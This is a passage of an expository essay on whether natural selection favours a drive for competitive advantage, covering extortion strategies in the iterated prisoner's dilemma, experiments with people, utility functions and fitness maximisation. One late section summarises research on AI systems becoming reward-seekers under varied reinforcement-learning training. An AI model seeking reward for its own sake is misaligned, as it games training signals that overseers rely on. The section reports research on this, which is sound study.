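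Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, examined extortion and a related controlling strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff at 2. They tested the controlling strategy against *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. When the two meet, the controlling player gets about 2.45 and its opponent gets 2. But two controlling players get only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore weakly dominates the controlling strategy, even though it loses every match between them. In simulations with 1,024 individuals, the controlling strategy died out, as the replicator equation predicts.

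Adami and Hintze found that a controlling strategy can last if its users recognise and cooperate with one another. Such users can displace constant defectors once they make up more than a fifth of the population. This is a version of the secret handshake, and Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because opposing strategies will evolve to counter the recognition.

### Small populations and slow learners

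In very small populations, extortion can succeed because it reduces the average payoff of the extortioner's few competitors. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members could use any strategy based only on the previous round. With the payoffs they used, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about 10 or fewer. In larger ones, strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose.

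Extortioners can still help cooperation evolve in a large population. They get the same payoff as constant defectors when the two types meet, so they can become common by chance in a population of defectors. More cooperative strategies, which do badly among constant defectors, can then spread. Tit for Tat can play the same role.

Extortion can last in large populations if the two players belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. A host extortioner never plays another host, so it avoids the low payoff that extortioners get from each other. If the microbes evolve faster than the hosts, they gain at first by adjusting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts come to use extortionate strategies and the microbes evolve to cooperate with them. In one simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

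Because hosts evolve slowly, they are in effect committed to their strategy. Once its microbes always cooperate, a host could raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5 by defecting every time, but the microbes would then stop cooperating. The model shows that a self-serving rule can succeed when the other side adapts faster. It is less clear how often real hosts and microbes meet the model's conditions, and the model does not require hosts to try to finish ahead.

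### Winning by losing every match

While extortioners claim the larger share of any surplus, a *generous* strategy accepts the larger share of any loss. If the average payoffs fall below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, a generous player ensures that its own shortfall is a fixed multiple of its opponent's. For example, one strategy with a multiple of 2 always cooperates if its opponent cooperated in the last round. It cooperates with probability 1/8 if only the opponent defected, and with probability 1/4 if both defected.

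The two fixed relations determine the payoffs when this player meets the extortioner described earlier. The extortioner gets 2.2 (a surplus of 1.2 and a shortfall of 0.8), and the generous player gets 1.4 (a surplus of 0.4 and a shortfall of 1.6). The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Meets extortioner | Meets generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous player | 1.4 | 3 |

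The generous player loses every match against the extortioner, but generosity earns more than extortion against either type of opponent, so extortion is strictly dominated in this table. If individuals meet at random in a large population of only these two types, the elimination proof applies and extortion dies out, although the extortioner would win in a population of two.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff so that the other player gains more. Their simulated populations began with extortion and evolved towards generosity. When they allowed all strategies that remember one round, populations spent over a hundred times longer near the most successful generous strategies than expected by chance. This did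 not happen in very small populations.

A strategy can be too generous, though. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection doesn't favour any mutant replacing it. When selection is weak, a generous strategy of this kind is robust in a population of 100 only if its shortfall is at most about 1.97 times its opponent's. A more forgiving strategy would let some mutants gain too much by defecting.

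### Partners and rivals

In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) place most well-known strategies in two classes. A *partner* aims for mutual cooperation and ensures that an opponent who doesn't cooperate gets less than it would from cooperating. A *rival* never lets its opponent finish the repeated game ahead. Win-stay, lose-shift and generous strategies can be partners if cooperation is valuable enough and the game is likely to continue. Constant defectors and extortioners are rivals. Unconditional cooperators are neither, because they don't punish defection and can easily fall behind.

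If the expected number of rounds is finite, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never defect first, or two partners would lose some of the benefit of cooperation. A rival must never cooperate first, because its opponent might defect in that round and never let it catch up. Tit for Tat is both only in an endless game where a single round makes no difference to the average payoff. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, selection favours rivals when populations are small or matches short, and partners when populations are large, cooperation is valuable and mistakes are rare.

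A strategy that combined the two roles could cooperate in a large population without losing to anyone in a small one. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched exhaustively and found such strategies. They named one CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate while both players do, accept punishment after its own mistaken defection, punish an opponent's defection, recover cooperation afterwards, and in any other situation defect. CAPRI can therefore correct mistakes that would trap two Tit for Tat players in retaliation, and no opponent can exploit it in the long run. It did well in simulations under a wide range of conditions.

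CAPRI shows that never losing a long match is compatible with evolutionary success. But two CAPRI players do well because they cooperate, and neither finishes ahead. Being hard to beat protects a player from exploitation and doesn't require it to keep trying to increase its lead.

Cooperation also evolved in more recent simulations of large populations. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), individuals compare their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and tend to copy the more successful. With 1,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 1 per cent and strategies that remember two rounds, nearly every game reached the highest possible average payoff, including games in which players do best by taking turns to defect. Populations of 100 often failed to reach it, particularly in the donation game.

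Cooperation can break down when players who reciprocate become too forgiving by chance, which lets defectors invade. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a variety of strategies and slows this drift, but in a small population it makes cooperation less stable. Nowak found little cooperation at very low or very high mutation rates, so a large population is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation.

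### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The strong programs used a multiple of 3 and the mild ones a multiple of 1.5. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program.

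| Program | Students | Program's average payoff per round | Students' average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.280 |

The extortionate programs finished ahead of the students on average but earned less than the generous programs, which finished behind the students. If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about €0.37 a round. But they cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 per cent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, the figures were 40 and 76 per cent.

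Against the strong extortioner, students whose cooperation rate was 10 percentage points lower earned about €0.011 less per round and reduced the program's payoff by €0.029. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, so spite may not fully explain why they refused to cooperate.

The extortionate and generous programs also help distinguish possible motives. A payoff maximiser that understood the programs would cooperate with all of them. An advantage maximiser would defect against all of them, because cooperation increases an extortioner's lead and reduces the player's lead over a generous program. Neither drive explains why students cooperated twice as often with generous programs as with extortionate ones. Reciprocity and a concern for fairness fit this result better, although some students may not have had time to learn which choices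 earned the most.

Later experiments found conditions in which extortion is profitable. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people knew they were facing a computer and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and the extortionate ones earned more. This supports the view that concern for fairness towards another person had reduced extortion's earnings in the first experiment.

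Unequal power had a similar effect when people played one another. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which one player could regularly replace a co-player, who would then earn nothing for a while. Players with this power often made others cooperate while cooperating less themselves, and profited as a result. So although partner choice can protect people from a competitive individual, it can strengthen that individual's position if nobody else has it.

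In one experiment, a bonus for whichever player finished ahead also kept extortion going (*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, 2019). Extortioners refused to give way when their partners defected in protest, and the partners had to accept the unequal split. Because the bonus made finishing ahead part of the payoff, a payoff maximiser would have had a reason to compete too.

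### From strategies to drives

The simulated players in these models inherit rules for choosing moves, not aims, so an extortioner is not an advantage maximiser. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an advantage maximiser would defect every time and finish 5 points a round ahead, whereas the extortioner finishes only 1.82 ahead. Extortion makes sense for a player who needs to give an adapting opponent a reason to cooperate. A payoff maximiser has the same reason to use it, since extorting an opponent that always cooperates earns 3.73 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

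The failure of extortion in large populations shows that selection can remove a rule for winning matches even when opponents can learn and retaliate, but it is not direct evidence about the drive for advantage. To compare the drives themselves, we would have to work out how individuals with each aim would play.

Two payoff maximisers can sustain cooperation if the game is likely to continue, because each loses future payoffs by defecting. But cooperation is not guaranteed, because many outcomes, including constant defection, can be equilibria in a long repeated game (the folk theorem). Two payoff maximisers may therefore average anything from 1 to 3 each in a symmetric equilibrium.

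Two advantage maximisers can't sustain cooperation if every round counts towards the final lead. Either could go 5 ahead by defecting once and then protect its lead by continuing to defect. If its opponent retaliated by defecting too, both payoffs would fall equally and the lead wouldn't change. So the threat of mutual defection, which deters a payoff maximiser, doesn't deter an advantage maximiser.

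A payoff maximiser that recognises an advantage maximiser will also defect, because defection is its best reply. Being recognised therefore does not help the advantage maximiser here, although it can in the hawk–dove game. An advantage maximiser gains at most a little in the early rounds, before its opponent responds. If payoff maximisers cooperate with one another in a large population, it gives up about 2 units of payoff in each later round for that gain.

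## Whether selection can build a general drive

Every comparison so far assumes that a population already contains advantage maximisers and payoff maximisers. But selection can only act on variants that arise, and a drive that produces the right act in every situation is far more complicated than a change such as a longer leg. Even where harming rivals increases fitness, behaviours suited to particular situations may be enough, as they seem to be for toxin-producing bacteria and soldier wasps.

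### The case against a single rule

In the 1980s some researchers explained the variety of human and animal societies as the result of one rule applied in different circumstances. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested the rule "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) asked how an animal could follow such a rule. For simplicity, they measured success by the number of grandoffspring an individual has by the end of its life.

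Their first example is a choice between eating fruit and eating faeces. An individual that eats fruit and has six grandoffspring can't know how many it would have had on the other diet, because it has only one life. Watching others doesn't tell it either, since diet is only one of many things that affect how many descendants they have. The number of grandoffspring is also known only two generations after the meal, too late to guide the choice. An animal could choose by smell, but no smell is bad in itself. Dung flies, for example, are attracted to the smell of faeces. An animal that avoids foul-smelling food is therefore already using inherited knowledge specific to food.

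Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose one diet gives an animal an average of 1.0 surviving offspring a season and another gives 1.1, with ordinary random variation around each average. The animal would have to try each diet for roughly 800 seasons before the difference was twice the typical chance error. Selection can act on such a small difference because it operates across thousands of animals over many generations.

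The same fact, such as kinship, can also call for opposite behaviour in different situations. Cosmides and Tooby point out that an animal should avoid mating with close relatives, but help them when they are in need and keep away from them when it has an infectious disease. An animal that learned from experience not to mate with relatives, and generalised this to avoiding them altogether, would fail to help them. An animal also needs something that limits which acts it considers. When it faces a tiger, it has no time to work out how every possible act would affect its number of grandoffspring, so its options must already be narrowed to running, fighting and hiding.

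Cosmides and Tooby conclude that minds must contain specialised mechanisms for tasks such as choosing food, avoiding predators and recognising kin. Evolutionary psychologists often summarise the point by saying that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) compares Dunbar's rule to a chess program that would have no way to choose a move because its only instruction is "win".

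If people had a general drive to maximise descendants, they should keep trying to do so when their circumstances change. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who began to use tobacco and cannabis only recently. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for a supply lasting 12 hours, and walk back the same day. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. People in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. Both cases are easy to explain if people inherit particular appetites that used to go with having descendants. They count against a general drive for descendants, but not against every general drive, since a smoker may be maximising something else.

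### What an advantage maximiser would need to know

Cosmides and Tooby propose testing any supposed mental mechanism by asking whether it could solve its problem using the information available to the animal. A drive to maximise competitive advantage does worse on this test than a drive to maximise the animal's own payoff, because it also requires estimates of the rival's payoff, and an animal usually knows less about its rival than about itself.

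Selection could much more easily build a drive to be ahead in something visible, such as food or fights won, but that drive would track competitive advantage only roughly. An animal that always tried to have more food than its neighbour might waste effort when both had plenty. It might also ignore mates, which matter more to its reproduction than slightly more food.

Evidence that aggressive individuals have more offspring does not show that they have a competitive drive either. In a 1988 study of the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest whose villages often feuded, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that men who had killed someone had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. Symons argues that many mental mechanisms could produce this correlation. For instance, the men might have inherited a taste for violence, or they might have a general human tendency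 to imitate successful people and pursue whatever their culture admires. Chagnon assumed something closer to the second explanation.

Sexual reproduction raises a further difficulty for models in which the two drives compete. Symons reports an argument by Tooby and Cosmides that a complex mechanism needs many genes working together. Since sex reshuffles genes in every generation, a mechanism whose genes are present in only some individuals will rarely pass intact from parent to child. In the duopoly with visible drives, the population could settle at 18 per cent advantage maximisers. That mix would be hard to sustain if the drive depended on dozens of genes that the other 82 per cent lacked.

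The difficulty largely disappears if everyone has the same machinery for estimating and comparing payoffs, and individuals differ only in the weight they put on a rival's payoff. That weight is a single number and could vary as height does, so selection could shift its average in either direction. But the machinery would have to exist before selection could adjust the weight.

### What the argument leaves open

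Defenders of more general mechanisms can accept nearly all of this. Cosmides and Tooby's argument rules out a mind that starts with no knowledge and a single abstract goal, but not one that inherits many particular likes and dislikes and uses one general method of planning to satisfy them. An animal with such a mind would find sweet food and warmth pleasant and pain unpleasant, and it would choose whichever act it expected to bring the best overall result. Cosmides and Tooby themselves conclude that *some* innate mechanisms must be specialised, which leaves room for others, such as planning, to be general.

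The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a mixed view of this kind, accepting that perception and language depend on specialised systems but doubting that reasoning and problem-solving do. Cosmides and Tooby reply that perceptions can't guide behaviour usefully unless some equally specialised process draws conclusions from them. Their argument is a good reason to expect inherited values and expectations, but a weaker one to expect a separate method of reasoning for each kind of problem.

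Paul Turke, who defends studying the reproductive effects of human behaviour, argues that general planning might evolve because human culture keeps producing new social situations. Conscious thought, he suggests, allows people to imagine how these might turn out by combining information from more specialised abilities. Symons, who criticises Turke's defence, agrees that people do this. But he objects that the proposal is too vague to test, and that counting people's children would not show how such an ability works.

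In chess, the instruction to win is useless by itself, but a program that knows the rules and can search through possible moves will pursue a win in positions nobody has seen before. In 2017 AlphaZero learned to play extremely well from the rules and the results of games against itself. But it played many millions of games and received the result of each as soon as it ended. An animal that had to learn from its number of descendants would have only one life in which to do so.

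### Why novelty favours a utility function

Economists have asked why selection would give individuals a *utility function*, a set of values attached to outcomes, instead of fixing their choices directly. Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that the reason is that individuals face choices their ancestors never faced.

Suppose a bird can look for fruit in one of two trees. The first has fruit worth 2 on 60 per cent of visits, and the second has fruit worth 5 on 30 per cent of visits. The average values are 1.2 and 1.5, so the second tree is better. A bird that inherits a rule to prefer the second kind of tree does well here. If the bird moves to a forest where the first kind of tree has fruit on 90 per cent of visits, that tree is worth 1.8 on average and the rule leads it to the worse tree. A bird that inherits the values 2 and 5 and learns from experience how often each tree has fruit will choose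 correctly in both forests.

In this arrangement, the value of each fruit to the bird changes slowly, so selection can set it, while the bird learns what changes quickly. The arrangement helps more when circumstances change often. A species that has lived in the same forest for a million years may do just as well with the fixed rule.

Nikolaus Robalino and Robson extended the idea to games in 2016. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, their model favours individuals who learn what their opponents want and respond to it over individuals who have no response ready for a new game. This supports a general ability to predict rivals, but an individual can use that ability to maximise its own payoff without caring whether it does better than they do.

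### Why selection rewards nearer goals

In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the source of the earlier example of moths and light, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explained why selection would give animals a utility function that values more than the number of their descendants. An animal that perfectly understood how each act affects that number would need no other desire, and any extra fondness for food would only lead it to eat too much. But if animals misjudge the effects of what they do, selection can partly correct their mistakes by making some of the steps towards having descendants desirable in themselves.

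Suppose, for example, that a trip to find food reduces an animal's expected offspring by 0.2 through risk and effort, and the food adds 0.3, so the animal should go. If it wants only offspring and believes that the food adds only 0.1, it will stay at home. A direct liking for food can correct for this error. If the liking adds 0.2 to the value the animal places on the food, the total rises to 0.3 and the animal goes, even though it still underestimates the food's effect on its offspring.

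The correction suits the conditions in which it evolved. If food later becomes plentiful and an extra meal adds nothing, the animal will still value food at 0.2 and eat too much. Symons makes a similar point about the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it is still useful.

A liking for being ahead could evolve in the same way. If animals in a species underestimate how many more offspring high rank brings, selection would favour those that enjoy rank for its own sake, because they would fight harder for it than those that want it only as a way to have offspring. This is probably the easiest way for selection to produce something that looks like a drive for competitive advantage.

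But a desire for rank would be one desire among several. An animal that values food, safety and rank will trade them off, and will give up a contest for rank when the risk is too great. The strength of the desire would reflect how much rank had usually increased the number of offspring the animal's ancestors had, so the desire would tend to make the animal better at maximising its payoff in the conditions where it evolved. A pure advantage maximiser would never give up a lead for a larger payoff. The desire for rank could still lead to spiteful behaviour in a new setting where high rank no longer brought any benefit.

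### One preference or many habits?

Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, who wrote the paper on complexity costs, turned the choice between general drives and special habits into a model. Two players choose amounts a and b, and the first player's payoff is

a × (m + κb − a)

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much one player's act helps or harms the other. The earlier duopoly is the case m = 12 and κ = −1. Some players inherit a *habit*, which is a fixed act. Others inherit a *preference*, which is a weight α on the other player's payoff, and work out their best act each time. A payoff maximiser has α = 0 and an advantage maximiser has α = −1. Everybody can see everybody else's habit or preference.

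If only preferences are possible, the stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), which is −1/3 in the duopoly, as before. If habits are also possible, the answer is no longer unique. In a population with the weight −1/3, a seller that always produces 4.5 earns 13.5, the same as the residents, so selection can't keep it out. A population that always produces 4 is equally secure, since payoff maximisers can match its earnings of 16 but not exceed them.

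DiGiovanni and colleagues then add a small cost for working out the best act. The only stable strategy is now the habit of playing the Nash equilibrium of the payoff game, which in the duopoly means always producing 4. Against this habit, a payoff maximiser would also produce 4 but would earn slightly less because of the calculation cost. Before that cost, a seller with the weight −1/3 would produce about 4.67 and earn about 15.6, and an advantage maximiser would produce 6 and earn 12. Neither can gain by being visibly competitive, because a seller with the habit produces 4 whatever its rival does.

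In a single recurring game, then, selection favours neither of the two drives. It favours a habit that happens to maximise payoff.

The result can change when individuals play several games, because each new act has to be learned or inherited separately. DiGiovanni and colleagues apply a penalty to a habit for every different act it includes. A preference incurs one penalty for calculation and one for a single weight, which is used in every game. The table compares the penalties using values from one of their experiments, 0.00001 for calculation and 0.001 for each act or weight. For comparison, a player earns 0.25 in these experiments when neither player affects the other.

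| Different acts needed | Cost of habits | Cost of one preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.00101 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00101 |

In the simulations, populations of 10 players divided their time between two such games. In each of 30 rounds, most players switched to whatever would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population, and a few switched at random. When the penalty for each act was high enough, the population almost always ended up with a single preference, except when the two games were nearly the same or one was extremely rare, in which case one habit served for both.

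Which preference became stable depended on the mixture of games:

- If players hardly affected each other in either game (κ between −0.1 and 0.1), the weight was about zero, so players maximised their own payoffs.
- If one game had almost no effect on the other player and the other had a strong harmful effect, the weight was competitive. If the effect was strong and helpful, the weight was altruistic.
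- If half the games had κ = −0.5 and half had κ = 0.5, the weight was slightly altruistic. The formula for single games suggests why, since it gives −1/5 for the harmful game and +1/3 for the helpful one.
- If a strongly harmful game (κ = −0.75) was mixed with a mildly helpful one (κ = 0.05), the weight became competitive once the harmful game made up more than about a tenth of encounters.

None of these populations is evidence for an advantage maximiser. The most competitive weight the formula allows is −1/2, half that of an advantage maximiser, and it occurs at the most harmful value of κ in the model. The model also assumes that rivals can see each other's preferences. If they couldn't, a single general rule might still take fewer resources than many habits, but by the dominance argument, selection would favour the rule with a weight of zero.

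A weak point of this result is that the penalty for each extra act had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for calculation in the experiments, and these values are not based on measurements in animals. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may seem unrealistic, but argue that the penalty for being able to reason is mainly incurred once, at the start, whereas an animal has to learn every habit and also recognise when to use it. When the penalty for extra acts was lower, populations sometimes alternated between payoff maximisers and players with habits that exploited them.

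Complexity also weakens the secret handshake. A mutant that recognises its own kind and treats others differently is more complex than a player that always acts the same way. If that extra complexity lowers its fitness at all, the mutant can't invade a population that always plays the Nash equilibrium, because it earns no more against the residents than they earn against each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect a similar result across several games but have not proved it.

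### General drives across thousands of games

Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, compared general drives by having players with different drives play many different games. They generated symmetric games with two acts, drawing each payoff at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10. The number of games is 50,000 in the text but 5,000 in the caption to the results. Players could care about their own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, their own payoff minus the other player's, or *regret*, which is how far their payoff falls short of what the best reply would have earned.

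Each of these types came in two versions. The first assumed the other player was equally likely to choose either act. The second had no idea what the other player would do, and chose the act whose worst result was least bad by its own standards.

The following game, with payoffs to the row player, shows how the drives differ.

| | Other plays safe | Other plays bold |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 |
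| Bold | 2 | 10 |

A payoff maximiser that expects either act with equal probability plays bold, which averages 6. One that looks only at the worst payoff plays safe, because the worst payoff is 3 for safe and 2 for bold. A regret minimiser that looks only at the worst case plays bold, because its regret could reach 7 if it plays safe but only 1 if it plays bold. An advantage maximiser plays safe, because safe finishes 1 ahead against bold and neither player is ahead when both choose the same act. It ignores the 10 that each player would get if both played bold.

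The same is true in every game of this kind. An advantage maximiser chooses the act that outscores the other act, whatever it believes about its opponent, and ignores the payoffs when both players choose the same act. Two advantage maximisers always choose the same act, so the payoff they get played no part in their choice.

The next table gives average payoffs against the two main surviving ways of choosing.

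| | Meets payoff maximiser with even expectations | Meets regret minimiser with no expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Regret minimiser with no expectations | 6.636 | 6.629 |
| Payoff maximiser with even expectations | 6.634 | 6.633 |
| Payoff maximiser with no expectations | 6.462 | 6.455 |
| Advantage maximiser | about 6.3 | about 6.3 |

The last row may be mislabelled, because the published results appear to swap the labels "altruistic" and "competitive". The two versions of an advantage maximiser should behave identically, but the two rows labelled "competitive" differ, while the two labelled "altruistic" are almost the same. The main conclusion holds either way, because the altruistic and competitive types with even expectations both average about 6.3 against these opponents.

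With the labels corrected, the advantage maximiser does well against one type, payoff maximisers with no expectations. It averages 6.75 against them, slightly more than the 6.65 that regret minimisers get. But it still disappeared in simulations with the replicator equation, as did altruists and payoff maximisers with no expectations. Payoff maximisers with even expectations survived alongside both versions of the regret minimiser, one of which behaves exactly as they do.

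Galeazzi and Franke emphasise the success of regret minimisation. They prove that the regret minimiser is the only evolutionarily stable type of the four if no player has expectations about the other. If players lack expectations just 1 per cent of the time, regret minimisers still do better in a population of their own, but only by about 0.001. The advantage maximiser's shortfall of about 0.3, or 5 per cent, is hundreds of times larger.

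These simulations are the closest test of a *general* drive for advantage, because the same drive has to work in games of every kind. It loses because being ahead doesn't help in many of the games. But every type in the simulations already has a general rule for choosing, with no fitness penalty for having one and no competition from habits specific to particular games. Randomly drawn payoffs may also be a poor guide to real animals' encounters.

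### Two claims from 2026

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay published in April 2026, claims that selection favours one very general goal, more intelligence. It disputes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that an intelligent agent can pursue any goal with no extra difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. The essay argues that a claw helps in one niche but intelligence helps in all of them, so competition should favour agents that value intelligence and keep their options open. An agent devoted to making paperclips would also have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its understanding of the world changed, while its rivals would not have to do this. Critics reply that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones competition produces. One commenter adds that ants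 thrive because they suit their surroundings, and that small agents able to copy themselves with few resources might outcompete clever ones. The essay's author answers that ants are not competing with people for control of the future. But selection often removes what fails without picking out a single best design. Many companies survive by adding a fixed margin to their costs, without calculating the price that would maximise profit, and new species create niches for others. Intelligence may be useful in many niches without becoming anything's ultimate goal, and valuing intelligence is different from wanting to beat rivals.

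A more precise claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries out behaviour and training strengthens whatever earns reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward itself. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough. This resembles Robson's argument about novelty, with training tasks in place of new forests. The evidence from actual systems is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3, an openly documented model, to try to repeat an earlier finding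 about reward-seeking by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and did not find the effect. A system that seeks reward is also closer to a payoff maximiser than to an advantage maximiser, unless its reward depends on finishing ahead of others.

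## What selection justifies in models of rational agents

A model that treats animals or firms as maximisers might still predict what they do even if selection has produced no general drive. Economists and biologists often defend such models by saying that selection removes the unfit, so we can treat the survivors as maximising something, usually profit or number of offspring. This defence conflates three claims about the survivors.

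An individual *avoids dominated acts* if it never picks an option when a single alternative would do better whatever happens. It *behaves as if it were maximising* if its choices fit one consistent ranking of the options. It *aims* at a maximum if something inside it tracks a quantity and steers its behaviour to increase that quantity. The elimination theorems support only the claim that individuals avoid dominated acts. Modellers usually rely on the claim that individuals behave as if they were maximising, and which drive an animal has depends on what it aims at.

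### Avoiding dominated acts without maximising anything

Suppose an animal can feed in any of three patches, and what it gets depends on the weather.

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Patch C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Between two patches, the animal chooses the one that is better in more of the three kinds of weather. It never picks a dominated patch, which would be worse in all three. But it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can contain such a cycle, so the animal is not maximising anything. Its preferences are strict rather than ties between equally good patches, since it would make the same choices even if the patch it preferred gave 0.1 less in every kind of weather.

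Suppose each move between patches uses up 0.1. An animal that moves from patch A to C, then to B, then back to A ends up with 0.3 less than it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. Staying put dominates the round trip, even though each move avoids a dominated option.

Selection works against this rule only if animals often face such a series of choices. If each animal chooses once, before it has settled anywhere, and the three kinds of weather are equally likely, every patch gives 2 on average and the rule does no harm. How far selection makes a species' choices consistent therefore depends on how often its members face situations in which inconsistency harms them.

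If agents behave as if they maximise something, it is no safer to infer that they aim to. The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer would later find people still moving only on that road, and might think they had planned well. If the stations were moved to another road, the observer would find people moving on that one instead, although no traveller had changed course.

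### Imagining a trait as a choice

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which one a rational animal would choose if it wanted as many offspring as possible. In a 1998 essay comparing evolution with deliberation, Sober called this the heuristic of personification. It works well for predicting how a zebra's legs evolve, because a zebra's prospects depend mainly on its own speed.

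It can fail when individuals mostly meet their own type. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with assortment, selection can favour cooperation even though a deliberating agent would defect. The agent compares the two acts in the same circumstances, but selection depends on the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, who mostly meet different kinds of partner.

The philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* examines this habit of mind, which he calls agential thinking. According to a University of Bristol summary (2018), it involves treating an organism as if it were pursuing a goal and its traits as strategies for reaching that goal. Okasha thinks this requires "unity of purpose", which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as the organism's traits all serving one goal, usually its own fitness. Most organisms meet this condition reasonably well, but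 not perfectly. For example, some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm by destroying the sperm that lack them, which helps those genes but may make the animal less fertile.

Even a unified organism could aim either for many offspring or for many offspring relative to everyone else. If population size is fixed and only offspring that survive to adulthood count, these goals are the same, because an individual's expected number of surviving offspring is its payoff divided by the population's average payoff. The two goals differ when the population grows in some years and shrinks in others.

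In a variant of the earlier annual plant example, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Nearly all the plants are wet-year specialists, which leave 3 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry one. A rare generalist leaves 1.9 every year. An agent maximising its expected number of offspring would choose to be a specialist, which averages 2. But the generalist leaves 0.63 times the population average in wet years and 1.9 times in dry years, a mean of 1.27, so an agent maximising its expected relative fitness would choose to be a generalist. Selection also favours the generalist, which spreads.

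Relative fitness is not a perfect guide either. Once nearly every plant is a generalist, a rare specialist has 1.58 times the population average in wet years and 0.53 times in dry years. Its average is 1.05, so the same agent would now choose to be a specialist. But over one wet year and one dry year, the specialists' share of the population is multiplied by 1.58 × 0.53, or about 0.83, so they eventually die out. To choose the type that lasts, the agent would have to care about growth compounded over many generations.

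### Four meanings of "selection maximises fitness"

Textbooks on animal behaviour often state that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch argues that they disagree partly because the phrase can express four claims.

| | Once the population has settled | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | The average is as high as it can be | Selection pushes the average up |
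| Fitness of each individual | Every individual has the best available trait | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

Both claims about the average hold in simple models with a single gene, random mating, and fitness that doesn't depend on how common each type is, but they fail in more realistic models. In the dusty zebra example, selection lowers the average throughout. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran found, in a model with two genes, that selection can lower the average for another reason. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a gene that helps a parent may do harm in the combination its offspring inherits.

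The claim that every individual has the best available trait is closer to what economists mean by maximising. It allows for strategic situations, because "best" can mean best given what others do. In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone defects, the average payoff is 1, although everyone would get 3 if they all cooperated. Yet no individual could do better by cooperating while the others defect.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard counterexample to this claim. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose that people with one copy always survive, while those with none survive with probability 0.9 and those with two with probability 0.2. Under random mating, the variant settles at one ninth of all copies of the gene. About 79 per cent of newborns then have no copies of the variant, 20 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Average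 fitness, measured here by survival, is 0.91, the highest that random mating allows, but about four fifths of newborns lack the combination that would maximise their own fitness.

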